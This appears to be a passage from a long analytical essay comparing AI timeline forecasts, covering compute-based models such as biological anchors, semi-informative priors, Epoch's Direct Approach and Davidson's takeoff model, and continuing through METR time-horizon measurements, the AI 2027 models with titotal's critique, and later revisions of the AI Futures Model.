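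Yudkowsky still maintains that his critique was correct. Events have supported his view that 2050 was too late, and nobody in the 2026 exchange defends that date. His accuracy beyond that is harder to judge because he declined to give a probability distribution. The closest he came was an even bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, which Astral Codex Ten describes as not totally serious. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* calls Yudkowsky's forecast much better than Cotra's, but a forecast of only "well before 2050" is easier to get right than one that gives a probability for every year.

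His guess about GPT models has held up badly, although it hasn't been tested exactly, because nobody has trained one the size of a brain and later systems added new kinds of training. Models descended from GPT-3 can now complete tasks that take skilled people many hours, which is far beyond what GPT-3 could do. Karnofsky's expectation that a close relative of the GPT design would keep improving has held up much better. So has his doubt that a wholly new paradigm would take over by 2040, although that date is still far off.

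### What the framework's flexibility costs

Daniel Kokotajlo gave Cotra's framework its strongest defence, although he expected transformative AI much sooner than she did. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, he compared the framework to a climate model, and compared other methods to extending a line on a temperature chart. He thought it assumed almost nothing, because users could express nearly any objection by changing an input. He therefore advised people to put all their evidence into the framework rather than average its date with dates from other methods.

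Kokotajlo later recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. A sceptic asked why people don't admit that they start with an intuition and choose the inputs afterwards, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. He granted that people often fit models to what they already believe, and said that intuition is still central to his own forecasts.

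The framework can absorb so many objections because it does little more than compare the computing power somebody can buy with the amount they need using the methods available at the time. No arrival date could refute that comparison, but people can check some of its inputs separately. Crox could find the error in the estimate of algorithmic progress in 2025, without waiting for transformative AI. The biological anchors supply the compute requirement, which nobody can check in the same way.

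Even the arrival of transformative AI might not show which anchor was closest. Suppose it arrived in 2030, and the compute of the largest training run had grown 3.6-fold a year for the ten years after GPT-3. The largest run would then use about 10²⁹ FLOP. Because the anchors assume 2020 algorithms, a fair comparison must multiply this figure by ten years of algorithmic progress. If that progress is 1.5-fold a year, the result is close to the short-horizon anchor. If it is 3-fold, the result falls between the genome and medium-horizon anchors. If it is 16-fold, the low end of the estimate for catching up with existing models, the result matches the evolution anchor. Yudkowsky's Go example raises the same difficulty, because there may be no definite amount of compute that would have let 2020 methods produce transformative AI.

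## Compute-based reports that drop the brain or add feedback

Nobody could check the compute requirement in Cotra's model, and later reports handled it differently. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, first tried forecasting without it. Researchers at Epoch AI replaced it with an estimate based on how well language models predict text. Davidson later returned to Cotra's requirement, but in his new model AI speeds up its own development.

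### Counting the years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. This person has since learned only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability they could reasonably give to AGI by 2036. He defines AGI as a program that does virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human.

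He starts from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and begins as if one success and one failure had already happened. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance within 16 years. But it would also have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

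Davidson's fix is to start with a much lower chance. If the first trial has a probability of 1/N and n trials have since failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

The number v controls how strongly failures count. Starting from 1/100, a hundred failures lower the estimate to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly uses 1. He chose N by looking at how often comparable efforts had succeeded, including efforts to resolve famous mathematical conjectures and to build ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set as a goal. He settled on 300 and thought anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable, though he considered all these comparisons weak evidence.

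With N at 300 and 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 363/379, or about 96%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a popular visual summary, mistakenly gives 4% as the chance for the first trial. Using that figure in the formula would give about 15% by 2036.

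Besides counting each year as a trial, Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, which gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and each 1% increase in the compute of the largest AI system, which gives 15%. Both quantities were growing fast, so many more trials would fit in before 2036. He gave each of the three versions a starting weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His combined estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave anywhere from 1% to 18% by 2036.

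The method's main weakness is that it ignores how close AI is to AGI. A year in which AI systems learn to write software counts as a failure, just like a year in which nothing happens. In the version that counts years, six more years without AGI lower the chance for the next year from 1/364 to 1/370. Davidson listed this weakness. In 2021 he thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, since AI was then far from AGI, but by 2026 it makes them look too low.

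He meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence. The decades of failed promises of AGI that sceptics often cite barely lower the estimate in this framework. Anyone who gives a probability below about 5% for 2036 must do so mainly because they believe AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

### How long a model can pass for a human

Epoch's method, known as the Direct Approach, takes its compute requirement from experiments with language models. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, start from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the experiments behind Chinchilla:

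L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of fragments in the training data, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because an author's next word can't always be predicted. The other two terms are the model's error above that minimum, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

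Barnett and Besiroglu saw that this shortfall measures how easily a judge could tell the model's writing from a human's. In information theory, it is the evidence an ideal judge gets, on average, from each fragment. For Chinchilla, that is about 0.23 units. An ideal judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of nine to one, or about 2.2 units (the natural logarithm of nine), so ten fragments would be enough. The median guess at Epoch was that people need 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, which would mean Chinchilla could pass for a human for about 500 fragments.

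Epoch next estimated how long a model would have to keep this up to be transformative. It used scientific papers as a guide, and a poll of its staff gave a range of 2,000 to 222,000 fragments. By the formula, writing that passes as human for ten times as long takes about three million times as much compute. Going from 500 fragments to about 21,000, the middle of Epoch's range, would therefore take ten or eleven orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla used, for a total between 10³⁴ and 10³⁵ FLOP. That total is close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, although the calculation uses no information about the brain.

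Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model nobody can tell from an expert must be at least as competent as the expert. They give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster can identify only after watching 250 moves. Most games are over before then, so the program must play about as well as a grandmaster. The reverse doesn't hold, because a program can be excellent at Go and play nothing like a human. Perfect imitation is therefore one way to reach human-level ability, but others may need much less compute, so the method gives an upper bound on the compute needed.

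Epoch AI turned the bound into a forecast by lowering it. It measured how many orders of magnitude separated each estimate from 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time, and cut that number by two sevenths. An estimate of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, for example, becomes about 6 × 10³¹. The size of the cut is a judgement, and it strongly affects the forecast. Epoch then projected spending, hardware and algorithms much as Cotra had, but with ranges instead of fixed rates. It found a 57% chance that somebody could train transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029 and a 90% chance by 2084. The 90% date is so much later than the median because spending in the model eventually reaches a limit, after which the remaining cases take decades. Epoch presented these numbers as an extrapolation of trends and said they were not its researchers' overall view.

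One objection is that imitating the written record of work is different from doing the work. A scientific paper reports experiments that somebody carried out, but a model might learn to write a convincing paper with invented results, and a judge who saw only the text might never notice. Barnett and Besiroglu partly anticipate this by allowing the judge tools and unlimited time, so the judge can run a computer program to see whether it works. But no judge can check a new discovery just by reading about it. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, raises a related doubt about whether the mathematics applies to texts that contain new discoveries, since a model can't have trained on them.

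I think this objection weakens the upper bound more than the forecast. A model whose writing passes for a scientist's might still be unable to do a scientist's work, so the true requirement could be higher than the supposed limit. Models can also become competent by learning from tasks with checkable answers, which doesn't depend on sounding human.

Sempere liked the approach and recommended publishing it, but stressed that it forecasts only an upper bound, and only if the formula keeps holding far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. He also doubted that human judges can be treated as slow but otherwise ideal, because a model's text might be nearly perfect apart from an occasional obvious mistake that immediately shows a machine wrote it.

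The Direct Approach also depends on opinion more than its formula suggests. The range for the required length covers a factor of about 100. Each factor of ten adds 6.5 orders of magnitude to the compute requirement, so this range alone spreads the requirement over about 13 orders of magnitude. Its advantage over biological anchors is that people can test parts of it now. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time until they are 90% sure who wrote it, to measure how much slower they are than an ideal judge. They also suggest checking whether the method would have predicted the compute that programs needed to master chess and Go.

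### Letting AI speed up its own development

In Cotra's 2020 model, the rate at which AI improves doesn't depend on what AI can do. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) adds that dependence. In its model, AI that can do some of the work of designing algorithms and chips makes both improve faster. It also makes the economy grow, which leaves more money for training. The next AI system then has more effective compute and can take over more of the work.

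He first had to estimate how much AI can do at each level of compute. His central guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, an AI system able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP, and one able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value, would take 10³². He was very uncertain about this gap of four orders of magnitude and thought anything from one to eight plausible.

The speed at which AI crosses that gap comes from adding three growth rates:

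growth in effective compute = growth in software + growth in FLOP per dollar + growth in spending

Davidson models software and hardware progress with what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research produces progress but each further improvement takes more research than the last. If R is all the research done so far, the efficiency of software is proportional to R^r. Davidson puts r at about 1.25 for software, so doubling the total research more than doubles efficiency. If total research grows by 25% a year, software efficiency grows by about 1.25 × 25%, or 31%. For hardware, he puts r at about 5.

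In the equation, automation increases the amount of research done each year. If AI does half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. AI can also do its own half many times over, but that helps only up to a point, because the human half limits the total. Davidson's formula multiplies research output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³, where x is the share of tasks that AI does. Research goes 1.25 to 2 times as fast at 20% automation, 2 to 8 times as fast at 50%, and 4 to 64 times as fast at 75%.

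Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Davidson's estimate of 1.25 is only a little above 1 and depends on an estimate of past research spending that he calls shaky. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also stop the acceleration. Davidson still thought it more likely than not that software progress would speed up by itself at this point, and that superintelligence would follow AGI within a year.

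Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model with the same compute requirements. In his central scenario, help from earlier AI systems accounts for about six years of the difference and larger budgets for about two. Running AI systems for longer, instead of training bigger ones, brings the date forward by about five more years, while some other changes delay it.

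If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap between 20% and 100% automation makes AGI arrive *sooner*, because partly capable AI arrives earlier and has longer to help.

The model leaves out training data and assumes that companies put each new AI system to work immediately. Davidson also calls his rules for how investment responds to progress "hacky". He kept Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress, but noted that a faster one would bring AGI two to five years closer.

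### What Crox's rerun changed

Crox's 2025 update shows how much depends on such inputs. Using Epoch's growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Using Crox's lower compute requirement with the old growth rates moved it to 2032, and making both changes moved it to late 2028.

To find the lower requirement, he placed the AI systems of late 2024 on Davidson's curve, at about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and 2.5% automation of AI research. He then read off how much more effective compute they would need to reach 100%. This is a sensible way to use new evidence, but nobody had measured the 2.5%, and he thought 1% and 10% were also possible.

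His published date of about 2030 is an average over three scenarios, which reach full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. It is not purely a rerun of Davidson's model, because he calculated the scenarios in a spreadsheet that omits Davidson's feedback loops and added the effect of AI research by hand near the end. The feedback has little effect in these scenarios until the last year or so, because most of the progress before then comes from growth in compute and better algorithms.

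### Later versions of the feedback model

Epoch's GATE model works in much the same way as Davidson's. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both take their compute requirement from biological anchors, divide research into tasks that AI gradually automates, and use a semi-endogenous growth model to estimate how much research improves software. If the two models gave similar dates, that would be weak evidence for either, because an error in the anchors would affect both.

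In September 2026 Tom Davidson of Forethought published "Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)", which addresses a factor his 2023 model left out. If he is right, progress after automation would be slower than in that model, but the feedback loop would remain.

Google DeepMind's safety planning also takes this feedback loop into account. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) cite research on economic growth models for the view that automated research could plausibly set off runaway progress. They conclude that people might have very little time to notice and fix problems, so AI may have to do some of the safety work.

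### Why the dates differ

| Forecast | Event | Central compute requirement | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | AGI | None | After 2100 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Training run for transformative AI is affordable | About 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2052 |
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | Training run for transformative AI is affordable | About 6 × 10³¹ FLOP after the downward adjustment | 2029 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do all cognitive tasks | 10³⁶ FLOP | 2043 |
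| Davidson, 2023, lower requirement | AI can do all cognitive tasks | 10³¹ FLOP | 2034 |
| Crox, 2025 | AI can automate the whole economy | 2 × 10³² FLOP | About 2030 (average of scenarios) |

Semi-informative priors give a late date because the method leaves out everything people know about AI's progress. Most of the ten-year gap between Cotra's model and Davidson's 2023 model also comes from the method, since he kept her requirements and added feedback. But changing only the compute requirement moves Davidson's date another nine years earlier, from 2043 to 2034.

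The Direct Approach has the earliest median in the table and includes no feedback, so its early date must come from its inputs. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, effective compute has to grow by 6.8 orders of magnitude to reach 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. At Cotra's growth rate of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, that takes until 2040. Without the downward adjustment, it takes until about 2047, only five years before her median. Epoch's faster growth rates account for most of the remaining difference from Cotra's median. In October 2023, Epoch raised its range for yearly growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246%, after deciding to follow the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the largest.

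Feedback also makes the forecast date less sensitive to the compute requirement. Raising the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP delays Cotra's date by 19 years, from 2043 to 2062, but delays Davidson's by 12, from 2038 to 2050. Davidson paired higher requirements with wider gaps between partial and full automation, which gives AI longer to help.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that compute-based models now put their central estimates in the 2030s. They call for independent researchers to test the assumptions behind the influential models. That seems especially worthwhile for the inputs these models share, such as Cotra's anchors and Epoch's growth rates, because the models can agree with one another even if a shared input is wrong.

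## Forecasting from the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters who rely on compute have to guess how much capability a given amount of training will produce. METR, the research group where Cotra now works, measures capability more directly, by how long people take to do the tasks that an AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calls this length the AI's time horizon. The first results came out in March 2025, and within weeks other forecasters were using them to predict when much larger events would happen.

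### How METR measures a time horizon

METR began with 170 tasks. The shortest 66 take a person one to 30 seconds each. In one of them, the person picks the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 are software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours. The other seven are research engineering problems in machine learning, from a set called RE-Bench, which METR rates at eight hours each. A program scores every answer.

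METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks METR had no human times, so its researchers estimated the length. Each AI then tries every task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rates:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

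Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points give a β of about 0.6. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the same fit puts 20% success at about 52 hours. METR had no task longer than 30 hours, so it had no data for that part of the curve.

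A horizon of five hours means that the AI has an even chance of success, on average, at tasks that take a person five hours. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person, and its chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

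### Doubling times and error bars

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Across the 12 leading models in between, Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

In early 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its estimates. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228, and more than doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. The long-run trend hardly changed, but the recent one got steeper, as METR's comparison of the two versions shows:

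| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

(The figure of 196 days includes models that came out after the March 2025 paper. METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the long-run figure for version 1.1 combines old and new estimates.)

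The common statement that horizons now double about every four months comes from the 131-day (4.3-month) doubling time. Part of the change comes from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper.

The estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. METR calculates 95% intervals for them by randomly resampling the tasks and attempts thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 first ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Version 1.1 changed the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes and narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, said he had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half.

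The trend is steadier than the individual horizons because all the models are tested on the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope stays about the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

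An error that affects only long tasks would be more serious, because only recent models can do those tasks. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on just five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. If those estimates are too high, some of the recent acceleration isn't real. ErnestScribbler raises a similar worry, that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but didn't have enough data to test it.

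### Saturation, and the tasks METR added

By February 2026 the best models were solving most of the longest tasks, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that to put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model fails, and it had almost run out of them. He thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

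At this point small choices had large effects. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the Opus 4.6 estimate from 12 hours to just over seven. Oddly, giving the model a perfect score on every task under 15 minutes also cut it, to nine hours. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten the curve and move the 50% point towards longer tasks. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

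METR's latest update, from 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update as evidence on how far AI could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's reporting that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The acceleration that Lee doubted has therefore held up on harder tasks.

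The models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How well the measure carries over to real work

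Critics had expected such a gap. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected in January 2026 that METR tested models on contrived tasks and timed a small, biased sample of people. METR's tasks require no cooperation with others, mistakes in them rarely have consequences, and a program can score every answer. Kwa and colleagues had partly examined this by rating their tasks for "messiness", based on features such as a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This is better evidence for the trend than for any particular horizon, and even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

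Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR applied its method to other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and found that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

The best evidence on real work comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to the success rates at the midpoints of those two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This rough calculation from two points implies a doubling every five months, which is faster than the long-run trend.

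The levels do differ, since 2.2 hours is about an eighteenth of a 40-hour working week. Much of that gap could come from whose work is timed. METR times people who are new to the code, and when it gave some of its own repair jobs to contractors, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the work, OpenAI might estimate two to eight hours for a task that METR puts at 40.

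This explanation works less well at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, calculates an 80% horizon of nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools. Projections of METR's measure from general capability scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Real work can probably go wrong in more ways that have little to do with a task's length, and a forecaster who needs reliable AI should expect it later than METR's chart suggests.

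### Extrapolating to a month of work

A forecaster extrapolates by counting the doublings between the present horizon and a target. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes to a working month of 167 hours is a factor of 35, or 5.1 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would reach a working month 36 months after the model's release, in November 2028. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, it would take 22 months, until September 2027. The table shows the same calculation from both ends of the error bar and from the 80% horizon.

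| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 7 months each | At 4.3 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 49 min (low end) | 6.5 | 46 months | 28 months |
| 4 h 49 min (estimate) | 5.1 | 36 months | 22 months |
| 20 h 25 min (high end) | 3.0 | 21 months | 13 months |
| 27 min (80% success) | 8.5 | 60 months | 37 months |

Even an elevenfold uncertainty about the starting point moves the forecast date by only 15 to 25 months, because growth is exponential. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by about as much.

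Kwa and colleagues made the same calculation and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031, which now looks late. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A doubling time of 4.3 months implies about 33 hours by November. Leading models are now at about 40 hours, so the faster rate has been more accurate, though the new tasks make the comparison inexact. A working month is two doublings from 40 hours, which would take until about June 2027 at 3.6 months each, or until January 2028 at seven.

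A month-long horizon is only a score on a certain kind of task, and it doesn't by itself imply any of the events that timeline reports forecast. A forecaster also needs to estimate how long a horizon the event requires. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over, since METR expects an AI that needs half as many interventions to fail in more complicated ways. Most projects that last months also involve other people, and the original suite had no tasks of that kind.

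### The two models behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project made such an estimate for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence within a few years. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic led the supporting timelines forecast, which used two models to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can replace a company's best engineers.

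The "time horizon extension" model starts from METR's trend. Its inputs are the current doubling time, the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and the 80% horizon of the best model at the time (15 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). It adds time for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and accounts for AI speeding up research along the way. The forecasters gave most inputs a range, and a simulation drew from those ranges many times. With Lifland's inputs, the median arrival year for a superhuman coder was 2027.

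The "benchmarks and gaps" model estimates when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench's seven tasks, then adds time for each difference between those tasks and a real engineering job. These gaps include the length of the tasks, the size and complexity of the code, the lack of quick feedback, and the need to handle several projects at once. With Lifland's inputs, this model gave 2028. His own median was later, at 2030, because he allowed for things that both models left out.

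In a little under half the runs of the time horizon model, growth was faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, then n doublings take

10d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

If d is 4.3 months, the 9.4 doublings from 15 minutes to a 167-hour work month take 27 months on this curve, compared with 40 at a steady rate. The total time for n doublings never exceeds 10d, or 43 months, however large n gets, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

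People can keep working on a problem for as long as it takes, so an AI that matched them at everything would have no task length at which it started to fail. METR's author calls this a good argument that growth in task length will eventually be faster than exponential. Growth might also speed up because the skills needed for a one-year project may be nearly enough for a two-year one, while going from one-minute to two-minute tasks might require new skills. Neither argument shows when the doublings would start to shorten, or by how much.

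### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal's main objection was that the arguments for faster growth may show that the horizon must one day become infinite, but they don't justify a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting immediately. If each doubling takes 5% less time instead, the 27 months in the example above become 33. titotal also showed that several other curves fit METR's points and lead to very different futures.

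The curve's results also depend very little on where it starts. Suppose the best AI of early 2025 had a horizon of 0.9 seconds instead of 15 minutes, a thousand times shorter. With steady doubling, AI would reach a horizon of one working month 43 months later, but on the curve with shrinking doublings the delay is only about ten months. A defender of the model could fairly reply that nobody would propose this curve for an AI that fails at one-second tasks, since the argument for it is about long projects. That doesn't undermine titotal's point that, in these runs, METR's measurement of the present horizon affects the forecast much less than the guess about how quickly doublings shorten.

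titotal's third objection was that the curve doesn't match the past. Run backwards, each earlier doubling takes longer. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of an hour and a 4.3-month doubling, it takes about 91 months to get down to GPT-2's two seconds. The two models came out 72 months apart. This is a moderate miss, and a steady 4.3-month doubling misses by more, at 46 months. But *AI 2027*'s model also assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which makes progress before 2025 slower still and the fit worse. METR, which compared curves on its data up to March 2025, found that a steady exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, the family to which the shrinking-doublings curve belongs.

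The description of the benchmarks and gaps model included a logistic curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal read the code and found that the simulation didn't use the curve. Instead, it drew the date from a range the forecasters had chosen by judgement. The gap for task length also used an assumption about faster-than-exponential growth similar to the other model's, so the two models were not independent checks on each other.

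Lifland replied in a comment on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. They agreed that titotal had found several mistakes and unclear descriptions, promised to fix most of them and offered a $500 bounty. Lifland first said the criticisms would not significantly shift their overall median, then added that the resulting changes might.

They kept the approach. Lifland argued that some of the most important factors have no data yet, and that leaving them out would also be a guess. He defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement, and considered the forecast the least bad one available. titotal thought a model with so little empirical support shouldn't carry that kind of authority. Lifland is right that a steady exponential is an assumption too. But his defence effectively concedes that the early dates came largely from the forecasters' judgement, while many readers took them for a projection of METR's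 data.

The disputed parameter still matters in the group's December 2025 successor model. According to METR, changing how quickly doublings get easier can move that model's forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

Later measurements have not settled the shape of the curve. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform*, a 2025 thread by tdo, read *AI 2027*'s faster-than-exponential line as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, but Claude Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours within months, though METR had by then corrected a curve-fitting error that had made 80% horizons too low. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the long-run figure, which counts against a single steady exponential since 2019. But it is no shorter than the 89 days METR had already measured for models since 2024, so there is little sign yet that each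 doubling takes less time than the last.

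## The AI Futures Model and its revisions

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the two timelines models behind *AI 2027* with a single one, the AI Futures Model. It still starts from METR's time horizons, but it adds a feedback loop like the one in Davidson's 2023 model. The group revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026, moving the dates earlier each time.

### Three stages linked by effective compute

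The model measures an AI's capability by its effective compute. The effective compute of a company's best AI determines how much of the company's coding that AI can do and how good its research judgement is. More automated coding lets the company run more experiments, and better judgement lets it learn more from each one, so its algorithms improve faster. Better algorithms and new chips raise the effective compute of the next AI, and the cycle repeats.

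In the first stage, AI automates coding. The share of coding tasks it can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve levels off at 105% because a curve that levelled off at 100% would never reach it, and the modellers think AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. The stage ends with an Automated Coder (AC). Even then, the company's limited supply of chips for running experiments limits progress.

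In the second stage, AI acquires what the modellers call research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting the results. In August 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo both estimated that better taste lets the best human researchers get about four times as much out of the same experiments as the median researcher. The stage ends when AI reaches the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

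In the third stage, AI has better taste than any human and uses it to build successors with better taste still. Progress then speeds up if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and fades if not. The August revision added a delay to this stage, because a better algorithm has no effect on the AI until the company trains a new model with it. The delay makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

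### A twenty-year difference from one parameter

The December model uses METR's time horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The forecaster picks the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would have, and the model extends the trend until it reaches that length. Kokotajlo picked three years of working time, which is almost 14 doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes.

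Over that many doublings, the forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling is easier than the last. The parameter for this is the one that can delay the Automated Coder by about two decades. Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's time horizon paper, suspects in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this parameter precisely.

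A simplified calculation shows why the effect is so large. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5, uses months instead of the AI Futures Model's effective compute, and leaves out any help from AI.

| Each doubling takes | First doubling 5.5 months, AC needs 3 years (December) | First doubling 4 months, AC needs 1 year (April) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | Mid-2029 | Spring 2028 |
| The same time | Early 2032 | Late 2029 |
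| 10% more time than the last | Early 2038 | Early 2033 |

The right-hand column uses the values Kokotajlo adopted in April 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group had switched to version 1.1 of METR's estimates, in which recent horizons grow faster, and added newer models that continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

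Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's two dates are close to those in the top row of the table. With steady doublings, the same inputs give dates 20 to 33 months later, so the assumption that doublings get easier still shifts the date by more than all of Kokotajlo's April changes combined.

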